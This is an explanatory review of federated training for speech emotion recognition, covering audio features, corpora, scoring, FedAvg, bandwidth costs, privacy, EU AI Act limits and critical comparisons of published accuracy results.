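# Federated training of speech emotion recognition: accuracy, differing client data and privacy

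## What is speech emotion recognition, and why train it without collecting recordings?

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of predicting a speaker's emotion from the sound of an utterance. The input is a short recording, usually a sentence or one turn of a conversation, and the output is one label from a fixed list of four to six categories, such as neutral, happy, sad and angry. *Fuzzy-FedAvg* (Pervez, Latif and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including customer service, voice assistants, monitoring for depression and teaching software that responds to a frustrated student. Developers usually build such a system by gathering recordings from many people on one server and training a model there. In federated training, the recordings stay on the phones or in the organisations that made them, and only changes to the model are sent to the server. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how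 much accuracy the model loses and how much the changes reveal about the speakers.

### From sound wave to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second, so a three-second utterance becomes 48,000 numbers. Hardly any of these numbers means anything alone. Any audible emotion lies in longer patterns of pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality, so most systems first convert the wave into features that make those patterns easier to find.

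The most common starting point is the Mel-spectrogram. Software cuts the wave into frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and uses a Fourier transform to measure how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then adds up the energy within a few dozen frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. A common formula for this mel scale is $m = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$, where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 units on the scale, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers only about 20. The finished spectrogram is a grid of time against frequency that a neural network can process much like an image.

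Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress this further. For each frame, a second transform expresses the band energies as a weighted sum of curves, ordered from smooth to wiggly, and the software keeps only the first dozen or few dozen weights. These capture the broad shape of the spectrum but not the fine detail, some of which reflects pitch. Because pitch matters for emotion, designers often measure it separately.

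Emo-Base, a hand-designed feature set computed with the openSMILE toolkit, does this more thoroughly. It takes 26 measurements per frame, including loudness, pitch and MFCCs, adds the rate of change of each, and summarises all 52 over the utterance with 19 statistics such as the mean, range and quartiles. This gives 988 numbers for an utterance of any length.

Newer systems get their features from a pretrained speech encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of speech, mostly without emotion labels. One such encoder, APC, learned by predicting upcoming frames from earlier ones. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) ran several of these encoders over each utterance and averaged the last layer's output over time, which again gives one fixed-length list of numbers.

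The last step is a classifier, often a small neural network. It computes a score for each emotion, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the most probable label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the correct label more probable. If the encoder stays fixed, only the classifier needs training, so a phone has less to compute and send.

### The recordings behind the evidence

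Almost everything known about federated SER comes from three collections of recordings. Pervez and colleagues list ten earlier studies from 2020 to 2024. Eight used the IEMOCAP corpus, six used CREMA-D, two used MSP-Improv, and none used any other. Their own 2026 experiments use IEMOCAP and CREMA-D.

IEMOCAP has ten actors, five men and five women, who performed scenes in pairs, some scripted and some improvised. Researchers usually keep only the improvised scenes, because a script ties particular words to particular emotions and a model could learn the words instead of the tone. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak a small set of scripted sentences in different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion. MSP-Improv aims at more natural speech. Its 12 participants improvised scenes designed to draw out an emotion, and it also includes 2,785 utterances in what its makers call a natural condition.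 The counts below, from Feng and colleagues, cover the four emotions that all three corpora share, and only the improvised conditions of IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv.

| Corpus | Speakers | Neutral | Happy | Sad | Angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 1,099 | 947 | 608 | 289 | 2,943 |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 1,972 | 1,219 | 588 | 1,019 | 4,798 |
| MSP-Improv | 12 | 2,072 | 1,184 | 739 | 585 | 4,580 |

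These are small datasets for machine learning, and the usual subset of IEMOCAP leaves out more than two thirds of its 10,039 utterances. If each speaker is treated as a separate client (a device or organisation that trains on its own recordings), IEMOCAP provides ten clients with about 294 utterances each, while CREMA-D provides 91 with about 53 each. Both have far fewer clients than a service with a hundred thousand phones.

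A label in a corpus of acted speech records the emotion an actor set out to portray, or the one that listeners heard, and these can differ for the same clip. Neither records what the actor felt. Actors also tend to perform emotions clearly, whereas people on the telephone are often mildly annoyed, amused and tired at once, or hiding what they feel. Sorting such speech into four categories loses much of this detail before any model is involved. The European Union's AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives a broader reason to doubt the whole technology, stating that emotional expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual".

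The weakness matters less when comparing two ways of training. If a federated model and a model trained on pooled recordings learn from the same clips with the same labels, the gap between their scores is still informative, even where the labels are a poor guide to feeling. But a model that labels 70% of acted clips correctly may do much worse on ordinary conversation, and testing on these corpora cannot measure the difference.

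### Scoring a recogniser

Plain accuracy, the share of utterances that a model labels correctly, misleads when one emotion dominates. SER researchers therefore often report unweighted average recall (UAR). The recall of an emotion is the share of its utterances that the model recognises, and UAR is the plain mean of the recalls:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct}_c}{\text{total}_c}$$

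Here $C$ is the number of emotions. Suppose a test has 100 utterances, of which 88 are neutral and 4 each are happy, sad and angry. A model recognises 86 of the neutral ones, one happy, one sad and none of the angry. Its accuracy is 88%, but its recalls are 97.7%, 25%, 25% and 0%, so its UAR is 36.9%. A program that always answered "neutral" would also have 88% accuracy, but its UAR would be 25%, the same as blind guessing among four classes.

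The gap between accuracy and UAR is smaller on the standard corpora, but it is still there. A model that recognised 80% of the neutral, happy and sad utterances in the IEMOCAP subset but none of the angry ones would have an accuracy of 72% and a UAR of 60%.

The drawback of UAR is noise. In the 100-utterance example, each angry clip moves the score by more than six percentage points. Small differences in UAR between two methods are suspect when the rarest emotion has few test clips, especially when a study reports a single run.

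The choice of test speakers also affects the score. A speaker-independent test uses only people whose voices were not in the training data. If the same people appear in both, a model can use what it learned about how each one normally sounds, and its score overstates how well it will do with strangers. With a small corpus, keeping the speakers separate leaves few to train on. Holding out two of IEMOCAP's ten speakers leaves eight, and the result depends on which two were held out, so researchers usually rotate the held-out speakers, retrain each time, and average the scores.

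In federated training, the people whose phones train the model may also use it, so it can be reasonable to test on new recordings from the same speakers. The resulting score measures how well the model works for participants. It is not interchangeable with the score from a speaker-independent test, which measures how well the model works for new users.

### What else is in a voice

An SER system needs only the speaker's emotion, but a recording reveals much more. The words may contain names, addresses or a diagnosis. The voice is distinctive enough that banks use it as a password, and it also carries cues to gender, age, personality and health. Some systems send acoustic features to the server instead of audio to hide what the person said. This helps hide the words but does much less to hide the speaker's identity and traits because, as Feng and colleagues point out, the same speech signal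 that conveys emotion also carries traits such as age and gender.

Pooling puts all of this in one place. An untrustworthy service provider, or an intruder who broke into the server, could mine the recordings for traits that speakers never meant to disclose. Feng and colleagues consider both cases. A store of recordings also outlasts the purpose for which people gave them. Tools for extracting information from speech keep improving, and a person whose voice has leaked cannot change it like a password. Pooling also costs money, because audio files are large and somebody has to pay to transmit and store them. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (Li, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection about sensor data generally.

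### Leaving the recordings where they are

Federated training lets a developer train a model without collecting the recordings. A server sends the current model to a set of clients, each client trains it on its own speech, and the server combines the results into a new shared model, repeating this until the model stops improving. The recordings never leave the clients' devices. This fits the data-protection principle of minimisation, under which an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires. It does not guarantee privacy, because the results that clients return can still contain information about their recordings. The method also assumes that each client has labelled speech to train on, but labelling their own phone calls is a lot to ask of users.

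It also does not settle whether anyone may use the finished model to read people's emotions. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, in the official text from the Council of the EU, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service for this purpose, or using AI systems to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This includes inferring emotions from voice, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that infers from a student's voice that the student is furious. The rule does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, or detecting a raised voice or a whisper unless the system uses that to infer an emotion. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Act's chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament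 Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added two prohibitions on sexual material to Article 5 but did not change the clause on emotions. Other emotion recognition from biometric data counts as high-risk, and the rules for that category apply from 2 December 2027. The prohibition does not depend on how a developer trained the system, so an employer that trained a recogniser on its employees' phones without collecting recordings would still break the law by using it to track their moods at work.

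## How does federated training of an emotion recogniser work?

Each cycle of federated training is called a round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated training in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for tasks such as ranking photos and predicting the next word on a phone keyboard. Speech emotion recognition (SER) researchers have mostly used the method unchanged.

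### One round

1. The server selects some of the clients, usually at random. A phone normally volunteers only while it is charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each selected client the current model, which is a long list of parameters.
3. Each client trains the model on its own labelled utterances. It runs a batch of them through the model, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and works out the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.
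4. Each client returns a model update, either the gradient or the retrained parameters.
5. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and starts the next round.

All clients in a round start from the same model, and the averaging depends on this. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network alone.

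### FedSGD and FedAvg

In FedSGD, the simpler scheme, each client computes one gradient and the server takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $K$ is the number of clients taking part, $n_k$ is the number of training utterances on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over those clients. The gradient from client $k$ is $g_k$, with one number per parameter. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. (Feng and colleagues omit $\eta$ from the formula, although they use a learning rate in their experiments.) In the original version a client computes $g_k$ over all its data, but in SER work it often uses a single batch.

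A gradient is a reliable guide only close to the point where the client computed it, so the steps have to be small and FedSGD needs many rounds. FedAvg gets more out of each round by letting clients take several steps before they report back. Client $k$ copies $w_t$, splits its utterances into batches, and for each batch $b$ applies

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss on that batch and $\nabla \ell$ its gradient. It goes through all its batches $E$ times and returns the resulting parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server then takes an average weighted by the amount of data:

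$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Suppose three clients hold 20, 30 and 50 utterances. One parameter starts the round at 0.40 and comes back as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.44. The weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the new value is

$$0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.44 = 0.41$$

The server does the same for every other parameter. The first two clients each moved this parameter by 0.10 in opposite directions, but the shared value moved by only 0.01. This is fine if the disagreement was noise, but it is an early sign of client drift if the disagreement came from real differences in the clients' data.

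Clients can also send the changes (here +0.10, −0.10 and +0.04) instead of the new values. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning under Federated Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes a system with 64 clients that works this way. Sending changes hides nothing from the server, which can add each change to the starting value to get the new value. If every client takes just one step on all its data at once, FedAvg gives exactly the same result as FedSGD.

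### The settings that matter

Feng and colleagues use a set-up typical of the field. Their classifier takes between 512 and 988 features per utterance, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and outputs scores for four emotions. Training runs for 200 rounds, with 10% of the clients taking part in each. Under FedAvg, each of these clients makes one pass over its data in batches of 20. On CREMA-D, with a fifth of the 91 actors held out for testing, about seven clients train per round, and each client takes part about 20 times.

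A client's local pass takes only three gradient steps, because each actor has about 53 utterances and a fifth of them are held out for validation. FedAvg is therefore close to FedSGD here, and the experiment provides little evidence about clients that train for hundreds of steps between averages.

More local passes generally mean fewer rounds, which helps on phones because communication limits training more than computation does. With the digit images spread evenly over 100 clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but only 18 rounds of FedAvg with 20 local passes in batches of ten. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, the saving was smaller: FedSGD needed 483 rounds and FedAvg 173. On a text task, a very large number of local passes made training stall or diverge. SER researchers tend to use few local passes. *FedAudio* (Zhang, Feng and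 colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for audio tasks, also uses one, while Pervez and colleagues assign two, four or eight depending on the power of the simulated device.

Selecting more clients per round increases traffic in direct proportion. Yüksel (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Federated Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, used three clients per round instead of all five, and total traffic over 50 rounds fell from 23.81 to 14.29 MB. In two other studies, adding clients did not clearly improve recognition. Zhang and colleagues trained on CREMA-D with 7, 21 and 36 clients per round and got F1 scores (a measure that combines recall and precision) of 68.8%, 68.9% and 67.6%. These scores are effectively the same, since their standard deviations were between 2.6 and 3.9 points. Pervez and colleagues also found no steady rise in UAR when they went from 8 to 10 to 12 clients per round out of 30.

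The selection of clients is also less random than it looks. McMahan and colleagues point out that phones belonging to speakers of American and British English will probably be plugged in at different times. Most of the clients available to train a speech model at a given hour could therefore share an accent.

The learning rate needs adjusting whenever the other settings change. Feng and colleagues used 0.1 for FedSGD and 0.0005 for FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 1 and, for FedAvg, chose 0.01 on IEMOCAP and 0.1 on CREMA-D. Such a search is easy in a simulation, where a researcher can rerun the whole training overnight. With real phones, each of which might join only a few rounds a day, every trial would take up users' time and bandwidth.

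Emotion classifiers seem to need relatively few training rounds. *Adaptive Federated Fine-Tuning of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 rounds for emotion recognition but 1,000 for keyword spotting, which means detecting a fixed set of spoken commands.

### What a client has to send

The size of a message depends on how many parameters the client trains. At four bytes per parameter, Feng and colleagues' classifier is 0.66 MB with 512 input features and 1.15 MB with 988. The classifier is small because the speech encoder stays frozen. A client downloads the encoder once, runs each recording through it once and stores the features.

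The next step up is to train small modules added to the encoder. An adapter is a pair of layers, inserted into each encoder layer, that reduces the signal from, say, 768 numbers to 128 and then expands it again. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the encoder's weight matrices unchanged and learns a compressed correction to them. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but LoRA writes the correction as the product of a 768-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-3,072 matrix, which together have only 30,720. One such pair in each of 12 layers makes about 0.37 million parameters, the number *PEFT-SER* (Feng and Narayanan, 2023) reports for wav2vec 2.0 Base, a widely used encoder.

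The third option is to train whole layers of the encoder. In Guo and colleagues' federated experiments, clients trained the first 3, 6, 9 or all 12 layers of the same encoder and classified from the last layer they trained. The table estimates the message size for each option, using Feng and Narayanan's parameter counts and about 7.1 million parameters per encoder layer. The upload times assume 1 MB per second, which McMahan and colleagues took as the upper end for phones in 2016.

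| What the client trains | Parameters (millions) | Size of one update | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.4 | 1.6 MB | 2 seconds |
| Classifier and LoRA | 0.77 | 3.1 MB | 3 seconds |
| Classifier and adapters | 2.77 | 11 MB | 11 seconds |
| Classifier and three encoder layers | 21.7 | 87 MB | 1.5 minutes |
| Classifier and whole encoder | 95.4 | 382 MB | 6.4 minutes |

Over 20 rounds, a client would upload and download a total of about 64 MB in the first case and 15 GB in the last. Larger encoders widen the gap. *KanAdapter* (2026) compares added modules of 8 to 16 million parameters, or 32 to 64 MB, for a speech model. Fully tuning that model would involve about 333 million parameters, or 1.3 GB.

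The sizes for LoRA and adapters are calculations, since both SER studies trained centrally, but researchers have already used such modules in federated training for speech recognition. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning for Speech-to-Text Tasks* (2024) reports a LoRA set-up that tunes 4.5 million of a model's 144.5 million parameters.

LoRA and FedAvg are not fully compatible, because averaging LoRA's two small matrices separately is different from averaging their products. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. If one client returns 1 and 1 and another returns −1 and −1, the product is 1 for both clients, so each has a correction of 1. Averaging each number across the clients gives 0 and 0, which produces a correction of 0.

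A phone can have a lot of computing to do even when its messages are small. With a frozen encoder, it can reuse its stored features, but with LoRA or adapters it has to run the entire encoder on every pass and backpropagate gradients through it. Training whole layers also takes a lot of memory. Guo and colleagues measured about 1.6 GB for emotion recognition with all 12 layers and 1.3 GB with three, so cutting three quarters of the layers reduced memory use by only 15%.

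Federated training doesn't save bandwidth for clients this small, even though audio files are large. At three seconds per utterance and two bytes per sample, the 53 utterances of a CREMA-D actor take up about 5 MB, while 20 uploads of the smallest classifier described above take 13 MB. The argument for federated training on phones with little speech therefore has to be based on privacy.

### Making clients out of a small corpus

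No public corpus of emotional speech comes from a federated service, so researchers divide an existing corpus into simulated clients. The way they divide it determines what sort of deployment the results could apply to.

The most natural method is to make each speaker a client, as Zhang and colleagues do with IEMOCAP and CREMA-D. Each client then represents a personal phone that hears only its owner, so each has a distinct voice, as it would in real use. But the CREMA-D actors all recite the same few sentences in the same set of emotions, whereas real phone owners differ in what they talk about and how often they are angry.

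IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, which would give very few clients, so Feng and colleagues split each speaker's data in IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv into ten equal parts and treat each part as a client. They argue that a person's recordings may be spread across a phone, a tablet and a computer. Ten devices is a lot for one person, though, and on IEMOCAP each would hold only about 29 utterances. About 80 clients train on IEMOCAP, but their data still comes from only eight speakers.

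A random split assigns utterances to clients without regard to who is speaking. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues, 2025) divides CREMA-D this way among five clients, with about 941 training utterances each and the emotions in equal proportions. No phone would hold such a mixture of voices. The closest real case is a group of similar call centres, each serving a cross-section of the same public. Each client's test clips come from the same random share as its training clips, so the test is not speaker-independent.

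Two other splits fall in between. Yüksel makes each of IEMOCAP's five recording sessions a client, so each client has two speakers, as a shared household device might. Pervez and colleagues divide utterances among 30 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which lets them control how unevenly emotions are distributed across clients. They compare the most skewed version to a contact centre or mobile-health service with a specific group of users.

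Li and colleagues label a study a "simplified setup" if it divides the data in a way that could not occur naturally, for example by putting many people's faces on one phone. By that standard, a random split is a poor model of phones but may be an acceptable model of organisations.

### Phones and organisations as clients

Training across phones (cross-device federated learning) and training across hospitals or call centres (cross-silo) use the same formulas under very different conditions. A phone service may have hundreds of thousands of clients, each with a few utterances from one person and an unreliable connection. A group of hospitals may have five or ten, each with recordings of thousands of people, permanent servers and staff who could label some of the speech. Every hospital can take part in every round and can readily send a 382 MB message. Unlike on phones, sending model updates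 also uses less bandwidth than sending the recordings. A thousand hours of uncompressed speech is about 115 GB, while 20 uploads of the entire encoder and classifier total less than 8 GB.

The privacy benefit also depends on whether the clients are phones or call centres. With phones, speakers keep their own recordings. A call centre already has all its callers' recordings, so federated training only prevents them from being sent on to the server or other companies. However, a call centre's update blends many callers, while a phone's usually reflects one person.

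SER simulations mix these two cases, with as few clients as a hospital network and as little data per client as a phone. They also use every client repeatedly. By contrast, in the largest experiment of McMahan and colleagues, on social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, the server picked 200 clients per round and reached its target in 35 rounds, so at most 1.4% of the clients took part in training. Nobody knows how an emotion recogniser would behave under those conditions, because no emotion corpus has enough speakers to test it.

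### The state of deployment

As of December 2026, no one has publicly reported training a federated emotion recogniser on real users' devices. The published evidence comes from simulations and a small physical test bed. Li and colleagues surveyed papers up to November 2023 and did not credit any of the ten speech emotion recognition studies they assessed with training or deployment on differing devices. Most later work still relies on simulation. Pervez and colleagues list simulated clients among the limitations of their 2026 study, and Yüksel leaves tests on real Windows, Android and iOS devices to future work.

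For their test bed, Mohammadi and colleagues connected four Raspberry Pi computers and one similar board over wi-fi to a laptop that acted as the server, and put a share of CREMA-D on each board. Training with FedAvg took about 60 rounds and seven and a half hours to reach 75% accuracy. The weakest device dropped out three times and the next weakest twice, and the server had to wait for slow devices in every round. The procedure therefore runs on cheap hardware, but the speech was still acted, the labels came with the corpus, and nobody was using the devices for anything else. Mohammadi and colleagues also mention products such as Amazon Alexa and the Fitbit Sense as examples of where SER has uses, but do not report that any of them uses federated training for an emotion recogniser.

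Federated training has got further with keyword spotting than with emotion recognition. Li and colleagues describe a study that trained a keyword spotter on real users' devices and used the users' behaviour to correct its labels. Someone who wakes a voice assistant by accident will usually ignore it or cancel, which indicates that the keyword spotter made a mistake. Emotion recognition lacks a similar signal, since people seldom react in a way that shows whether their mood was classified correctly.

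## How much accuracy is lost compared with pooled training?

Several studies have trained an emotion recogniser both on pooled recordings and on the same recordings divided among clients. In the two clearest comparisons, both from 2022, federated training with FedAvg scored between one and five percentage points lower than pooled training when tested on new speakers, a gap close to the random variation in the scores. Two studies from 2026 report that federated training did slightly better, but weaknesses in both make this doubtful.

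### Two comparisons from 2022

Zhang and colleagues ran a small network on features from the pretrained APC encoder. It had two convolutional layers, a recurrent layer that reads the frames in order, and two layers that produce a score for each emotion. They used the same network and optimiser for pooled and federated training. In federated training, each actor was a client. On IEMOCAP, eight of the ten actors took part in every round, and the other two were used for testing.

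In *Privacy-preserving Speech Emotion Recognition through Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, Tsouvalas, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2022) trained a convolutional network on Mel-spectrograms of two-second segments and averaged its predictions over each utterance. They randomly divided the improvised IEMOCAP clips among ten simulated devices, 80% of which took part in each of 100 rounds. They tested on new speakers, holding out one recording session at a time, and separately on new clips from speakers in the training data. Their "unweighted accuracy" is the same as UAR. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which Tsouvalas and colleagues don't give.

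| Study | Corpus and test | Measure | Pooled (%) | FedAvg (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | IEMOCAP, new speakers | F1 | 58.95 (4.95) | 53.80 (6.61) | 5.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CREMA-D, 7 clients per round | F1 | 70.05 (1.12) | 68.80 (2.58) | 1.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CREMA-D, 21 clients per round | F1 | 70.05 (1.12) | 68.93 (3.34) | 1.12 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CREMA-D, 36 clients per round | F1 | 70.05 (1.12) | 67.63 (3.87) | 2.42 |
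| Tsouvalas and colleagues | IEMOCAP, new speakers | UAR | 62.58 | 60.52 | 2.06 |
| Tsouvalas and colleagues | IEMOCAP, known speakers | UAR | 69.04 | 64.78 | 4.26 |

The largest gap, 5.15 points on IEMOCAP, is also one of the least certain. Its standard error would be about 3.7 points if Zhang and colleagues used five test splits, one for each recording session, and if the pooled and federated scores were independent. They probably aren't, because a session with two hard-to-read actors should lower both. Subtracting one score from the other within each session would remove this shared variation, but Zhang and colleagues publish only the averages. On CREMA-D, the gaps are smaller than the spread of the federated scores, which is two to three times the spread of the pooled scores. Federated training may therefore make results less predictable even where it hardly changes the average.

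Keyword spotting gives a much clearer result in the same benchmark because its corpus has more than 100,000 recordings from 2,618 speakers. Pooled training reached 91.36% accuracy and FedAvg 88.44% to 89.00%, with standard deviations of at most 0.51 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried FedOPT, in which the server treats the average change as a gradient and applies an adaptive optimiser to it. FedOPT reached up to 91.05% in keyword spotting, recovering nearly all the loss. In emotion recognition, it scored slightly higher than FedAvg on IEMOCAP (55.45%) but lower on CREMA-D (64.78% to 66.51%).

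Tsouvalas and colleagues write in their paper that federated training scores about four points below pooled training for new speakers and two points below for known ones. Their table shows the reverse, and it is the better guide because it gives the actual scores. Including a speaker in the training data raised the pooled score by 6.5 points but the federated score by only 4.3. Perhaps averaging the clients' models loses some of what each learns about individual voices, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

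The random division also makes these gaps smaller than one should expect in a phone service. When each of eight devices held one speaker's recordings, the federated scores were 59.55% on new speakers and 62.79% on known ones, and the gaps grew to 3.0 and 6.3 points. Pervez and colleagues report that two earlier studies, from 2020 and 2022, matched pooled training on IEMOCAP. Those studies also gave each client a random sample of the whole dataset.

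### Fine-tuning a speech encoder

The 2022 models were small. In March 2026, Guo and colleagues tested a setup closer to current practice by fine-tuning the wav2vec 2.0 encoder on four emotions from IEMOCAP. They divided the data by speaker, so each client had only some of the speakers, and each selected client made one to three passes over its data per round. The table converts their error rates to accuracy.

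| Encoder layers trained | Pooled (%) | Federated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| 6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| 9 | 59.9 | 64.3 |
| 12 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Federated training scored 1.1 to 4.4 points higher than pooled training at every depth. Guo and colleagues suggest that averaging acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the quirks of a small training set. This is plausible, because a large encoder can easily overfit a few thousand clips and the pooled model got worse once more than six layers were trained.

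However, a weak pooled baseline would produce the same pattern. In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) retrained a published recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, a similar encoder. They tested it on IEMOCAP speakers not used in training and got 69.6%. The original paper had reported 71.0% for wav2vec 2.0. The best pooled score in Guo and colleagues' table is at least seven points below both results, a bigger difference than any between their pooled and federated models. Part of the shortfall may come from their encoder, which had learned from 100 hours of speech, while the standard version learns from 960. But that would hold back both pooled and federated training, and it remains unclear whether better settings would have put the pooled model ahead.

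Their keyword results are another reason for caution. Pooled training had an error rate of 4.9% with 12 commands and 16.0% with 35, as expected, since the longer list is harder. Federated training instead had a higher error rate with 12 commands (17.5%) than with 35 (10.7%). Something other than the division of the data must have affected at least one of these runs.

Guo and colleagues also give no standard deviations, number of clients or test split for the emotion task. If the test set was one IEMOCAP session of about 1,100 clips, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points by chance, and three of the four gaps are no larger than that. The same uncertainty applies to their experiment with unequal devices, in which half the clients could train only the first few layers. Accuracy was 65.0% with FedAvg and 65.5% when the server averaged each layer separately, compared with 64.3%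 when all clients trained nine layers. The weaker devices did not visibly reduce accuracy, but these differences are too small to rank the three set-ups.

### Why scores from 55% to 99% cannot be ranked

Published scores for federated emotion recognisers mostly range from about 55% to above 99%, and some are lower. Scores differ widely even on the same corpus. Using FedAvg on CREMA-D, Zhang and colleagues got an F1 score of about 69%, while Pervez and colleagues got a UAR of 34.6%. Zhang and colleagues used four emotions, features from a pretrained encoder and one actor per client. Pervez and colleagues used six emotions, trained their network from scratch and gave most clients only one or two emotions. Because the setups differ so much, these scores don't show which method is better.

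Whether the test speakers also appear in the training data has one of the largest effects on reported accuracy. Antoniou and colleagues collected published IEMOCAP results for the same recognisers tested both ways. A HuBERT model scored 79.6% with shared speakers and 73.0% without, and wav2vec 2.0 scored 77.5% and 71.0%. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark that standardises the splits of six corpora, reports that half of earlier IEMOCAP studies used random splits, which can put the same speaker in both training and test. It also describes a subtler leak. The actors in a conversation talk over each other, so a clip of one often contains the other's voice, and both actors have to go on the same side of the split.

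Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared two ways of testing seven published models, none of them federated. They trained each model first with a random split and then with the test speakers excluded from training. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower with the second method. The largest drop was on the four-speaker SAVEE corpus, where one model fell from 88.1% to 25.0%. Guessing among the seven emotions would give 14.3%.

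Some of that fall comes from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the clips, for instance with the pitch shifted or the tempo changed. If a developer makes the copies before splitting the data, one version of a clip can end up in training and another in the test. The models that Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained with such copies lost 29 to 63 points, and those trained without them lost 7 to 31. Their strict test removed the copies and the familiar speakers together, and the models also differed in design, so the audit doesn't show how much each contributed.

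Familiar speakers improve accuracy even without any copies. *AlbEmo*, a 2026 dataset of Albanian emotional speech, includes a simple test in which a program compares each clip with the average features of each emotion. With averages from the same speaker, the program correctly labelled 77% of clips in EmoDB, a German corpus with ten actors, and 73% in RAVDESS, an English corpus with 24. With averages from all speakers together, it correctly labelled 64% and 51%.

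The choice of emotions and clips matters about as much. Random guessing scores 25% with four emotions but 12.5% with the eight in RAVDESS. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition on RAVDESS Dataset Using Transfer Learning* (2021) lists speech-only results on that corpus from 56.7% to 77.5%, and the highest came from a study that merged "calm" with "neutral". On IEMOCAP, many researchers merge "excited" with "happy", but some drop the happy clips. One model trained without them scored 73.7% in its original set-up and 63.8% when Antoniou and colleagues retrained it with the merged class and new test speakers. Two models in their review also scored about ten points higher on improvised scenes than on scripted ones, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvised scenes as more challenging.

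Results also depend on the measure used. In Yüksel's 2026 experiments on IEMOCAP, the proposed method had an accuracy of 35.2%, a UAR of 30.5% and an F1 score of 25.2% for the same runs. The study's FedAvg model had an accuracy of 32.5%, one of the lowest published results. This figure doesn't show how much accuracy is lost through federated training, because the classifier was deliberately small, about 29% of the samples had no audio and relied on text features, and there was no pooled model for comparison. Pervez and colleagues also don't report a pooled result, although their method uses pooled accuracy to assess training progress.

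The number of clients also affects the difficulty. Five clients with several hundred clips each have far more data to train on locally than clients that each hold one CREMA-D actor's recordings. Acted speech raises scores in all these studies, and some corpora are easier than others. Several pooled systems score above 95% on EmoDB, which actors recorded in a room without echoes.

### Checking a score of 99%

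Tawfik, Obeidat and colleagues (2026), in *FedEmoNet*, report some of the highest federated scores so far, 99.07% on EmoDB (seven emotions) and 98.96% on RAVDESS (eight emotions). Of their five clients, two held German speech from EmoDB, two held English speech from RAVDESS, and the fifth had a mixture. They trained for 30 rounds, with five local passes per round, using FedProx, a version of FedAvg that penalises a client's model for moving far from the shared one.

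Tawfik and colleagues' pooled model scored 98.62% on EmoDB and 98.26% on RAVDESS, and their federated model scored 0.45 and 0.70 points higher. Those differences amount to half a clip out of 107 in the EmoDB test and two clips out of 288 in the RAVDESS test. It is also unclear whether the two models had the same design, because Tawfik and colleagues call the pooled one a "Centralized TCN" in their table and a "Centralized TCN-Trans", which is a larger network, in the text. With FedAvg instead of FedProx, the federated model scored 1.8 points below the pooled one on EmoDB and 2.4 below on RAVDESS, which is in line with the losses in the 2022 studies.

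Tawfik and colleagues state that no speaker appears in both training and test, but their clip counts for RAVDESS are inconsistent with this. Each of the 24 actors recorded 60 clips, so a test set with all the clips from four or five actors would have 240 or 300, and theirs has 288. Each actor also recorded eight clips of every emotion except neutral, so the calm and angry counts should be multiples of eight, but each is 38. The counts fit a random 20% sample of each emotion, which would put clips from the same actors in both training and test.

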